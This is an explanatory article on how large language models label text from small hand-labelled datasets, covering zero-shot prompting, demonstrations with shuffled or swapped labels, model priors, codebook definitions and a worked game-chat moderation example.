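# Learning from very small labelled datasets with large language models

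## Small labelled datasets and the signal specific to them

Text annotation means giving each text in a collection a label from a fixed list, so that people can count and compare news reports, reviews or chat messages. Annotators usually work from a codebook, which defines the labels in writing and gives rules for assigning them. Codebooks exist because people label inconsistently without them, as *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) points out, and even with a codebook new annotators need training. They label a small set of documents and compare their answers with the reference labels before starting on the rest.

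Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now do much of this labelling. A team with a few dozen or a few hundred hand-labelled texts would like a model to label the remaining thousands by the same standard. Sets this small are common in practice. In *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Game Chat*, for example, Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) had only about 100 labelled matches for adapting a model to game moderation. But a model has already learned something about the task from its earlier training, so when it labels well, the team's own labels may have contributed little.

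### How a language model assigns labels

The model generates an answer to a prompt, the text it is given. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) shows a full example for a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. The prompt starts with an instruction to sort news stories into categories. It then lists twelve categories with definitions, clarifications and sample passages, followed by the story and a reminder to write only the category's name. Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced the label for a violent political demonstration, followed by several lines of explanation despite the reminder. A simple matching step compared the start of this output with the list of valid labels and recorded the match. An output that matches no label normally counts as an error, even if a human reader could tell what it meant.

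*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) set out most of the vocabulary for the different ways labelled texts can enter this process. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction and no labelled examples. A team can also put labelled examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt; the paper typically used 10 to 100. In-context learning is the change in the model's answers that the demonstrations cause. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, stay the same, so the change lasts only while the demonstrations are in the prompt. Fine-tuning alters some or all of the weights by training the model further on labelled examples, typically thousands or more at the time of that paper. In a footnote, the paper left open whether a model that improves with demonstrations learns a new task or recognises one from its training, a question that matters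 a good deal when labels are few.

Three terms are enough to understand most scores. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the dataset's. The base rate is the share of texts that carry a given label. F1 is computed for one label at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it uses the label) and recall (the share of texts with that label that it finds).

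An accuracy figure means little without the base rate. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) uses five main toxicity datasets, in which the share of positive texts ranges from 5.8% in a collection of tweets to 42.5% in a collection of game chat. A program that labelled every one of those tweets "not hateful" would be 94.2% accurate but have an F1 of zero for the hateful label.

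### Fifty chat messages

In a hypothetical example, a game company's moderators have labelled 50 chat messages under the company's own rule for disruptive conduct, marking 20 as disruptive and 30 as acceptable. The rule covers abuse and sabotage, such as telling the opposing team where a teammate is hiding, but allows swearing that isn't aimed at anyone.

A language model is told to flag disruptive messages without being shown any of the labels. It agrees with the moderators on 40 of the 50 messages, misses six that they marked, and flags four that they allowed. Its accuracy is 80% and its F1 for the disruptive label is 0.74, whereas answering "acceptable" every time would give an accuracy of 60% and an F1 of zero. The 80% accuracy is realistic, since Casanova and colleagues ran nine models on their five datasets and found an average zero-shot accuracy of 80.3%.

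On the 40 agreements, the moderators' label is the one the model would have given anyway. Those labels still have uses. They tell the company how well the model does, and they keep a correction from going too far, since a model that starts flagging sabotage should still leave ordinary tactical talk alone. But they do not mark any place where the company's standard departs from the model's. Only the 10 disagreements do that. (The count is slightly too blunt, because models also attach probabilities to their answers, and a label that confirms a 55% guess is more informative than one that confirms a 99% guess.)

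Some of the 10 may be the moderators' mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had a group of models relabel samples from four datasets, each recording whether one text is factually consistent with another. The models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the original labels. Two experts then judged the disputed texts without seeing either label, and found that the original was wrong in roughly 28% to 62% of the disputes, depending on the dataset. At those rates, three to six of the company's 10 disagreements would be labelling errors. This range is only a rough guide, because judging factual consistency differs from judging conduct in a game.

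At the game company Ubisoft, Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025, *Unified Game Moderation*) converted 15 public toxicity datasets to the company's categories and dropped every text on which the human label and the model's differed about whether it was toxic at all. This is a reasonable way to collect many clear-cut cases, and they planned to have moderators review the discarded texts later. Applied to the 50 messages, the same filter would remove the moderators' errors, but it would also remove the correct labels that the model disagrees with, which are the ones that could be used to correct its mistakes.

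### Where the right answer comes from

Annotation often has no independent standard, like arithmetic for sums, that can settle a disagreement between a model and the labels. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four working codebooks that define "protest". ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes events at which the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum and includes violent events. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows can therefore have different correct labels in different projects.

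Halterman and Keith distinguish errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying one. They consider only tasks where a fully specified codebook determines one correct label for each text. They concede that no codebook covers every edge case, and annotators have to settle what it leaves open, not always in the same way. A human annotator who finds a gap may ask whether labour strikes count, for example, but a model will usually return a plausible label, and the gap goes unnoticed.

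Moderation has the same problem in a stronger form. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) notes that definitions of toxicity vary between studies because toxicity depends on context and is partly subjective. Yang and colleagues describe how toxicity categories can also shift within a single company as business rules and legislation change. Ubisoft, for example, split its category for threats into life-threatening and other threats. No model, however capable, could infer that split from chat messages alone. Labels are one possible source of that information.

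### What counts as dataset-specific signal

Dataset-specific signal is the information in the labels about how texts should be labelled, beyond what the model's prior already supplies. The prior is the model's tendency to label a text in a certain way before it sees any labels from the dataset. The moderators' mistakes are not part of the signal, although a model can learn them from the labels too. Learning to answer with a single word from the list doesn't count either, however much it raises the score, because it isn't information about which label a text should get.

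The amount of signal in a dataset therefore depends on the model and the instruction. If the company pastes its rule about sabotage into the prompt and the model now agrees with the labels on 45 messages, the model has less left to learn from the same labels.

Written rules in a prompt can supply much of the information that a model would otherwise have to learn from labelled examples. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four open models sort political events into 15 categories. With category names alone, the average macro-F1 (F1 averaged over all the categories) was 0.457. With definitions, worked examples and rules for confusable categories in the prompt, it was 0.633. A team that tested only the category names would have overestimated how much a model could learn only from its labelled data.

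### Splitting a gain in two

A rise in score after adding demonstrations mixes signal with other things. To pull them apart, the company can put its 50 labelled messages into the prompt and score the model on other labelled messages under three conditions: with no demonstrations, with the demonstrations but their labels shuffled among them, and with the true labels. The gain then splits exactly:

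true − zero-shot = (shuffled − zero-shot) + (true − shuffled)

The first bracket contains what demonstrations contribute when their labels are unrelated to their texts. These demonstrations still show which labels exist, what an answer should look like and what sort of text to expect. Shuffling the labels also preserves the base rate, because the same 20 "disruptive" labels are still in the prompt. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports that models that process sound used the required answer format as often after labels were shuffled among the audio clips as before. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) divides the gains further, treating the range of labels and their format separately.

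The second bracket is the part of the gain that depends on each text having its correct label, so it contains the signal specific to the dataset. If the three scores were 80%, 84% and 87%, the company would have gained seven percentage points, four from the prompt and three from pairing texts with their correct labels.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, made this kind of comparison prominent. They tested 12 models, normally with 16 demonstrations, and replaced the true labels with labels drawn at random from the list. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, and most of the benefit of having demonstrations survived. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objected that averages over many datasets hid large differences. Its measure is the second bracket as a share of the whole gain:

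(true − random) / (true − zero-shot)

The ratio varied widely across 17 datasets, as did a related measure of how fast accuracy falls as more labels are wrong. The steepest fall was on a hate speech dataset, where accuracy dropped about 0.8 points for each percentage point of demonstrations with a wrong label. Pairing inputs with the correct labels may well matter more in content moderation than it does on average, though these figures come from models that are now very old.

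The split can be misleading. Shuffled labels can make the model less accurate. If the scores were 80%, 74% and 85%, the first bracket would be −6 and the second +11, for a gain of only five points. Part of that 11 is the model recovering from the harm done by the shuffled labels, which is not signal in the sense defined above. The published ratio would be 2.2 here, but it is capped at 1, which hides the harm. Shuffling removes any dependable link between text and label, but it does not make every label wrong. With 20 disruptive and 30 acceptable messages, 26 of the 50 keep a correct label on average. If the moderators repeatedly make the same mistake, a model that copies it will score higher on labels with the same mistake, and the second bracket will grow.

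The gains in many studies cannot be split this way. In the experiments by Casanova and colleagues, four demonstrations raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5%. They did not test shuffled labels, so it is unknown how much of the 1.2-point gain came from the pairing of inputs with labels.

### Three test cases

Suppose first that the model already gives every text the wanted label. The labelled dataset then contains no signal for it to extract, however carefully the team labelled. The team can still use the labels to confirm that the model is right, which may be all it needs. Real tasks can come close to this case. When He and colleagues reduced their 15 categories to cooperation versus conflict, category names alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.893, and the full written guidance added only about two points.

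At the other extreme, the labels are arbitrary codes. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) replaced label words with numbers, letters or symbols and removed the task description from the prompt. They also assigned the codes afresh for each prompt, because they had noticed that models tend to read "0" as negative. A model can only guess what each code means without correctly paired demonstrations, so nearly all of any gain must fall in the second bracket. Small models gained little, but with 16 demonstrations the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B matched the accuracy they reached with ordinary labels.

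That result is less impressive than it looks. A model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to learn which is 0 and which is 1, and a couple of clear examples could be enough for that. Nearly the whole score depends on the labels, yet they supply very little information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be mapping the codes back to concepts they learned in training. Codes for an unfamiliar distinction would be a much harder test.

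In practice, the hard case is a familiar word that a dataset defines in its own way. Casanova and colleagues reproduce several definitions of "toxic". One, written for online comments in general, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable remarks likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Another, from a gaming dataset, includes any message that harms reasonable enjoyment of the game. A polite message giving away a teammate's hiding place is arguably toxic under the gaming definition and almost certainly not under the general one. Because the model's prior understanding of such a word is right most of the time, its errors are hard to spot.

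A familiar label name can also lead a model to depart from the definition it has been given. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved each definition in a protest codebook to a different label name. Mistral-7B followed the new pairing on 10.8% of documents and the original pairing on 55.8%. The model is small and dated, and swapping whole definitions is a cruder change than moving a category's boundary, so we can't assume these percentages hold for current systems or subtler changes.

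Learning from the labels can also improve measured accuracy only a little. If four of the company's 10 disagreements are moderators' errors, a model that applied the rule perfectly would agree with 46 of the 50 labels. Following the rule could therefore raise accuracy by at most 12 points, from 80% to 92%.

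## What the model already believes about the task

Labels can add only what the model's prior lacks, so the game company needs some idea of what its model would do without them. Researchers estimate the prior from the model's answers because they can't read it directly from the weights, and different methods sometimes give different results.

### Measuring a prior

The simplest estimate of what the model already believes is its set of zero-shot answers, such as the labels that matched the moderators' on 40 of the 50 chat messages. These answers depend on the prompt. The baseline prompt in *Alignment Inertia* (2026) tells the model that it is a content moderator and asks for REMOVE or ALLOW, without giving a policy. Other prompts add either a permissive policy, which tolerates slurs that don't dehumanise anyone, or a strict one, which removes anything that might offend. The baseline prompt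 comes closest to the model's default, though even the word "moderator" gives some guidance.

Another way to estimate the model's prior is to give it demonstrations with random labels. When the labels have nothing to do with the texts, as in the shuffled-label control, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. This method works for small models that can't follow a bare instruction. However, it assumes that the model learns nothing from the random pairings, and the estimate will be distorted if they influence its predictions.

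A researcher can also ask the model to define the concept. This takes little work and needs no labelled texts, but models do not always apply the definitions they give. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But when the same models had to judge whether an example fitted a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. *PotARCin* (2026) reports a similar inconsistency in abstract puzzles, where models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour can be even less reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across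 25 Models* (2026) found almost no relation between how wordy a model rated itself and how many words it wrote (r = 0.12).

### Memorised texts or a learned concept

A model may also get a high zero-shot score because its training data included the test texts. Public datasets get copied into repositories and forums. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found significant contamination in over 16% of a popular exam-style benchmark for the open model Llama 2. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have no agreed definition of contamination. One criterion in the survey counts a string as memorised if a prompt shorter than the string can make the model reproduce it.

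Memorising texts helps a model only on those texts, whereas a model whose concept of disruption happens to match the company's will do as well on new chats as on old ones. If the company's own messages have never been public, the model is unlikely to have memorised them, but memorisation could still inflate the published results that the company uses to choose a model.

Casanova and colleagues looked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a text and asking it to continue. They compared the continuation with the real ending by shared word sequences, by the similarity of individual words in context, and by the similarity of the two passages as wholes. All three measures had strongly negative correlations with accuracy, between −0.71 and −0.80, because the texts that models reproduced best came from datasets that were hard to label. Once the researchers removed the average differences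 between datasets, the correlations shrank to between −0.15 and −0.19, which could easily be chance. On the game chat dataset, word overlap was almost zero (0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1), but six open models still averaged 90.2% accuracy without any examples.

This is decent evidence that the models were not reciting texts. It is weaker evidence that they had not learned the labels, since a model could have learned that a certain message counts as toxic without being able to recite it. The test also works poorly on chat, because 40% of a five-word message is two words, which is rarely enough to identify the message.

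### Does a matching definition predict accuracy?

The model's concept of the task might explain the scores if recited texts don't. Casanova and colleagues tested this with a measure they call definition-specific familiarity. They asked a model to describe the dataset's concept, such as toxicity, in its own words. They then ran this description and the dataset's official definition through six sentence encoders, which are programs that turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure is the similarity of the two lists, averaged over the six encoders.

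The nine models included GPT-4o-mini and ranged from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each labelled 1,000 texts from each of the five main toxicity datasets. The researchers added a sixth toxicity dataset for the analysis of definitions, which gave 54 pairs of model and dataset. They again removed the dataset averages to compare models on the same task. Models whose descriptions were closer to the official definition tended to be more accurate (partial correlation +0.41, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.62). The correlation was positive with every encoder and rose to +0.62 when the prompt contained four demonstrations.

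A correlation of 0.41 is useful for a measure that needs no labels, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy between models on the same dataset. The interval is about what 54 independent observations would give, but there were only nine models, each counted six times, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Subtracting dataset averages also doesn't remove differences in general ability between models. A better model may write a fuller definition and label more accurately without the first causing the second. The researchers describe the evidence as correlational.

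A single similarity score would hide the detail that matters most to the company. A model's description of disruptive chat could closely resemble the company's rule, including insults and threats, but leave out sabotage. The company would learn more by reading the two definitions side by side.

### Corrected answers and spoiled ones

In the same experiments, Casanova and colleagues tested whether a better prompt can overcome the prior. They took the texts that a model had labelled wrongly zero-shot and counted how often a new prompt led it to the right label. The new prompts contained a definition, four randomly chosen demonstrations balanced between the two labels, or both. They take the overall correction rate of 34.8% as a sign that prompting has limited power to correct mistakes.

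But a correction rate means little by itself. With only two labels, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so a program that flipped half of the answers at random would "correct" half of the errors. It would also spoil half of the right answers. The effect on accuracy depends on both rates:

change in accuracy = correction rate × share wrong − spoiling rate × share right

On the company's 50 messages, the model starts with 10 wrong answers and 40 right ones. A new prompt that corrects four of the 10 wrong answers has a correction rate of 40%. If it also spoils four of the 40 right answers, a spoiling rate of only 10%, the total stays at 40 right answers.

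Prompts that contained the right definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since every change either corrects an answer or spoils one, about 6.5 texts in every 100 went from wrong to right and 4.8 from right to wrong. The table compares these changes with flipping the same share of labels at random, and with the effect of four demonstrations on two other tasks, detecting irony and telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

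| Change from zero-shot, per 100 texts | Corrected | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flipping of 11.3% of labels (toxicity) | 2.2 | 9.1 | −6.8 |
| Right definition (toxicity) | 6.5 | 4.8 | +1.7 |
| Four demonstrations (irony and subjectivity) | about 16 | about 2 | +13.7 |

The right definition does far better than random flipping, so the models are clearly using it. But for every four errors they correct, they get almost three answers wrong that they previously had right. Results were much better on the tasks outside toxicity, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 78.8%, although the study again lacked a shuffled-label control. The limit on prompting in the toxicity data is evidently not general.

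At least half of the answers behind the 34.8% came from prompts with a *wrong* definition, borrowed from another dataset as a test. This makes little difference to the figure, because the right definition also corrected only about a third of the errors. If right and wrong definitions correct errors at similar rates, the correction rate is a poor measure of a definition's quality. The spoiling rate is more informative. It was about 6% for the right definition and, averaged over the nine models, between 6% and 14% for the wrong ones. In the most extreme case, a definition of hate speech led Mistral-Small to correct 73.7% of its errors on other datasets and to spoil 21.0% of its right answers. At those rates, a model that starts at 78% accuracy would stay at about 78%.

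Every prompt asked the model to report its confidence from 0 to 100. New prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90, a pattern that Casanova and colleagues call decision stickiness. Almost any disturbance would produce part of this pattern, because low-confidence answers change easily, and 51.8% is roughly what a coin flip would achieve. Some of the high-confidence errors that remained may also be correct answers scored against wrong labels, in which case the model should keep them. Nahum and colleagues found many wrong labels among those that differed from models' answers.

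Errors with very low confidence were also hard to correct, because many were fragments of game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", that nobody could judge without the surrounding conversation.

Repeated prompting corrected fewer errors than a single fresh prompt, perhaps because the models' earlier answers anchored the later ones. In a separate test on six of the models, the researchers added demonstrations, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, and showed each model its earlier answers every time. After three turns, the models had corrected 18.7% of their errors and 8.5% of their high-confidence errors.

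### Wrong definitions and steady confidence

The borrowed definitions also show that instructions still affect the model's answers despite its prior. Models flagged too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, when given narrow definitions that require an attack on someone's identity, and too many, by 9 to 13 points, when given two broad definitions that cover rudeness or disruption in general. On comments from the Fox News website, average accuracy ranged from 61.6% with a definition of gaming toxicity to 78.4% with a definition of hate speech written for tweets.

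Casanova and colleagues report that one wrong definition, the one for Fox News comments, scored higher than the right definitions, 82.6% to 82.0%. This is probably an artefact, because they tested each borrowed definition only on datasets other than its own. The average for the Fox News definition therefore leaves out the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest texts. Dropping that dataset raises the zero-shot average of the six open models by nearly two points, more than the 0.6-point advantage.

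Reported confidence hardly changed across these conditions, averaging 87.0% zero-shot, 88.1% with the right definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. A company that pasted in an outdated rule would therefore get no warning from the confidence scores. This isn't necessarily a fault in the models, since a message can clearly fit the definition in the prompt without anything to indicate that the company meant a different one.

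More blatant contradictions can lead a model to refuse to answer. In Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, GPT-4 did this when the definitions reversed the meaning of standard logical labels. Swapping definitions between labels had less effect. GPT-4's agreement with the original labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.83 to 0.74 for logical relations between sentences and from 0.42 to 0.27 for hate speech.

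### Tests on newer models

The models in the toxicity study date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may well follow definitions better. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model labelled the same texts under several published definitions of a concept, such as protest or terrorism, and could answer that a text lacked the necessary information. The researchers also reworded some definitions without changing their meaning, to show how many labels change through wording alone. The toxicity study lacks this control.

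Switching to a competing definition changed more labels than rewording the same definition did, for all six concepts and all three models. For protest, switching changed 39.5% to 47.1% of labels, while rewording changed 5.6% to 12.0%. The changes mostly went in the right direction. When the Crowd Counting Consortium's stricter 2024 definition of protest replaced the one from 2021, Gemma's label changed from "protest" to "not protest" for 264 texts and the other way for only 10.

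Hate speech was the least sensitive concept. Switching the definition changed 2.9% to 5.0% of labels, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% for rewording it. The models labelled at most 3.3% of these texts as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change, and the low sensitivity need not reflect a strong prior. Mamaev and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with, so their results show that current models respond to definitions but not how accurately they apply them. The rewording figures also suggest that some of the corrected and spoiled answers in the toxicity study were unrelated to the definition's content.

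Newer models still differ in their default thresholds for applying a label. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared detectors of toxic posts against human labels. GPT-5-mini found 98% of the posts that people had marked as toxic, but people had marked only half of the posts it flagged. GPT-5.4-mini missed more toxic posts but agreed better with the human labels overall. A team that upgrades its model may get a different prior, in which case its old measurements will no longer apply.

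Demonstrations can also overcome a very strong prior in some current models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested images that contradict what a model has learned about the world. In a counting task, many correct answers initially had a probability near zero. Adding 16 demonstrations raised that probability substantially and barely changed answers about ordinary images. Counting is easier than moderation because the right answer is visible in the image.

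### The pull of the prior in emotion recognition

Earlier studies examined how much of a model's answer comes from its prior even when the prompt contains correct labels. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) studied emotion recognition, where a text can carry several labels and people often disagree about them. They used 886 tweets with 11 possible emotions and 800 Reddit comments with seven groups of emotions. They tested models including Gemma 7B, two sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

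They measured the similarity between two sets of labels for a text by dividing the number of labels in both sets by the number in at least one. If a model answers "anger, sadness" and the dataset has "anger, disgust", the similarity is one third. They then gave the model correctly labelled demonstrations and compared its answers first with the dataset's labels, then with the answers it gave when the demonstrations were randomly labelled. The pull of the prior is the second similarity minus the first. For example, if the company's model agreed with the moderators on 84 of 100 new chat messages and with its own random-label answers on 93, the pull would be nine percentage points.

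Most of the models had a positive pull, so their answers resembled their random-label answers more than the correct ones. The pull was stronger in Llama 2 70B than in the 13B version and very strong in GPT-3.5, for which correct labels brought practically no improvement over random ones. Demux, a much smaller model trained on the task in the ordinary way, beat all of the large models, by more than 50% on the Reddit comments. The comparison is uneven, because Demux had a training set and the large models had 25 demonstrations, but it does show that the labels followed a pattern that a model could learn.

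The pull is an imperfect measure. Two runs of one model look alike partly because they share habits unrelated to the concept, such as how many emotions the model tends to list. Noisy labels also increase the pull by lowering the similarity to the dataset, even when the model has learned all it could.

Chochlakis and colleagues also measured how consistent the prior was, by changing the texts or the random labels in the prompt and comparing the answers across runs. Answers with random labels were no more consistent than answers with correct labels, whereas answers from a fixed prior should barely change. Consistency did improve with model size. A single random-label run is therefore a rough estimate of the prior, and a team that uses one should repeat it with different shuffles.

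The finding about size has not held up as a general rule. In the toxicity study, Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, corrected 44.2% of its errors, while Llama-3.1-70B corrected only 31.3%. In experiments that flip or reassign labels, models have also followed demonstrations that contradict their prior, and these models include the older open ones that Mishra and colleagues tested.

### Reasoning before answering

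A model might rely more on the examples if it worked through a text step by step. Chain-of-thought prompting is meant to encourage this by including written reasoning before the label in each demonstration. Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, had experts write the reasoning for demonstrations about emotions and moral values, and tested six models on 100 texts from each of two datasets. They also scrambled the prompts so that the text, reasoning and label in each demonstration no longer matched.

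The reasoning helped the smallest model a great deal on emotions but helped the best models little or not at all. The larger models' answers after proper demonstrations were closer to their answers after scrambled ones than to the dataset's labels. Yet people judged 95% of GPT-4o mini's explanations on the emotion dataset to be reasonable, and 89% when the prompt was scrambled. A reasonable explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has adopted the standard in its demonstrations. This result may not hold for current models, because the models tested are at least two years old and developers now train models to reason at length.

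### When a strong prior helps

The prior can be an obstacle, but it also accounts for most of the model's accuracy. On game chat, the six open models reached 90.2% accuracy with no labels, while answering "not toxic" every time would give about 57.5%. A model could hardly learn that much from scratch with fifty labelled messages. High accuracy doesn't always mean that the prior matches the task, though. The same models averaged 90.1% on tweets, where a program that never flags anything would do better if the sample kept the dataset's base rate.

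A further experiment in the emotion study supports this view. The researchers replaced the labels in the demonstrations with the model's own random-label answers, and scored the model against those answers instead of the dataset's labels. GPT-3.5's score almost doubled. The test is close to circular, since the model only had to agree with itself, but it rules out an inability to handle several labels at once as the reason for GPT-3.5's bad score. The model could apply a mapping from texts to emotions, but its mapping differed from the annotators'.

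A strong prior can also protect against bad labels. In *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contained the text to be labelled and a label for it, but the model was told to perform the task, not to copy. The more capable models, among them GPT-4o mini and Llama-3 70B, usually repeated the label when it came from the dataset, but much less often when it was random. Given a random label, their answers were closer to the dataset's label, which they had not seen, than to the one in the prompt. Chochlakis and colleagues used the cases where models failed to copy to find and replace doubtful labels, and small models trained on the corrected data performed better.

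However, automatic correction has the same drawback as Ubisoft's filter. Where the model's concept differs from the company's, automatic correction would overwrite correct labels as well as the moderators' mistakes.

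## Recognising a familiar task and learning a new mapping

If the model's concept of disruption differs from the company's, demonstrations can correct it only if the model learns from how they pair messages with labels. Researchers call this task learning. In task recognition, demonstrations only help the model identify a task it already knows. A model that only recognises the company's task will sort game chat into "disruptive" and "acceptable" by its own standard, while one that learns the task will also start to flag messages that give away a teammate's hiding place.

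Recognising a familiar task and learning a new mapping can both raise accuracy, so a better score doesn't show which one took place. In 2022 and 2023, four groups tried to distinguish them by changing the labels in the demonstrations, and they reached conflicting conclusions. The models they tested are now well out of date, but later work still uses their methods.

### Random, abstract and swapped labels

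Min and colleagues started the dispute in 2022 by replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and ran each in two ways, which they counted as 12 models. One way predicted the label from the text, and the other checked which label best predicted the text. Across 26 datasets, random labels lowered performance by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 points in multiple-choice tasks.

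In a harsher test, Min and colleagues made every label wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. It kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, as did a second model on both kinds of task. The researchers concluded that models make little use of the pairing between texts and labels.

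In 2023 Pan and colleagues tested recognition and learning separately. They defined recognition as using the texts and labels in the prompt but not which label belongs to which text, so random labels allow only recognition. They also replaced the label words with arbitrary codes, which require learning. Correct labels in ordinary words allow both.

The study covered 16 datasets and models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations, and even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With codes, accuracy rose with model size and more demonstrations until the largest models did better than with random labels. The rise was steeper for sentiment than for harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracy gap between correct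 and random labels also widened in larger models, which helps explain why Min and colleagues found so little difference, since most of their experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

Swapped labels, unlike codes, have ordinary meanings that a model must overcome. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave each model 16 demonstrations per label, with positive reviews labelled negative and negative reviews labelled positive. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the swap would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the swap more than three quarters of the time. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about 50%, as if the demonstrations had cancelled its prior without replacing it.

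Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the familiar meaning of a label. But size can't be the whole explanation, because they counted GPT-3 as a small model based on its behaviour, even though its largest version has 175 billion parameters. Training also mattered. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% with swapped labels, but Flan-PaLM, a version further trained on instructions, did not fall below chance. Yet with the labels "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. The extra training had made the models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at overriding familiar meanings.

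Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed both the claim that labels hardly matter and the claim that large models can override their prior. They measured performance at every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt and looked at the probabilities behind the answers. For example, if random labels lower a model's probability for "disruptive" from 95% to 60%, the labels have had an effect even though the model's answer stays the same.

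By this measure, random labels made predictions worse in almost every case where the model had beaten guessing when given correct labels. For LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model tested, this was true of all nine datasets. All but one of the models also did better than chance at learning which of two researchers had written a private message, which they could not have known beforehand.

With swapped labels, the models followed the demonstrations significantly more often than chance, but they were less certain than with ordinary labels. For LLaMA-2 70B, the entropy of the predictions was 0.17 higher on film reviews and 0.26 higher on hate speech. (Entropy is zero when a model is sure of one label and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 when it is evenly split between two.) The gap stopped shrinking before the demonstrations filled the available prompt space. Telling the models about the swap helped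 at first but not in the end. Kossen and colleagues inferred that a preference from earlier training has a permanent effect. Their models could read only a few thousand tokens, or word pieces, so the results don't show whether the effect persists in the much longer prompts that models accept today.

### What a Bayesian learner would do

A lasting plateau would be a problem for one of the main theories of in-context learning, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, a model has already learned all the relevant concepts in training, and it treats the demonstrations as evidence about which one applies. It combines this evidence with its prior by Bayes' rule. For two candidate mappings, the company's (C) and the ordinary one (O), the rule is:

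P(C | demonstrations) / P(O | demonstrations) = P(C) / P(O) × product over all demonstrations of [P(label | text, C) / P(label | text, O)]

The model starts with the odds P(C) / P(O) that the company's mapping applies rather than the ordinary one. Each demonstration multiplies these odds by the probability of its label under the company's mapping, divided by the label's probability under the ordinary mapping.

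Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the ordinary mapping, and each mapping gives its own label for a text a probability of 90%, leaving 10% for mistakes. An insult labelled "disruptive" doesn't change the odds, because both mappings predict that label equally well. A message that reveals a hiding place, with the same label, favours the company's mapping by 9 to 1. Three such messages multiply the odds in favour of the company's mapping by 729, which leaves the ordinary mapping slightly more probable. Four multiply them by 6,561, making the odds about 6.6 to 1 in favour of the company's mapping, a probability of 87%.

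The number of demonstrations this takes depends on how often the mappings differ. If they differ on 20% of messages, the rate at which the model disagreed with the moderators, then 20 random demonstrations from a large collection will contain four useful ones on average. The chance of getting at least four is only 59%, and raising it to 90% takes about 32 demonstrations. If a moderator mislabels a useful message, it favours the other mapping by 9 to 1 and cancels out a correctly labelled one.

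When the labels are swapped, the mappings differ on every text, so any four demonstrations should be enough. After 32, the odds would be more than 10²⁷ to 1. The prior counts only once, while every new demonstration multiplies the odds, so the prior's influence should soon disappear. A Bayesian learner would end up as certain with swapped labels as with ordinary ones, but Kossen and colleagues did not observe this.

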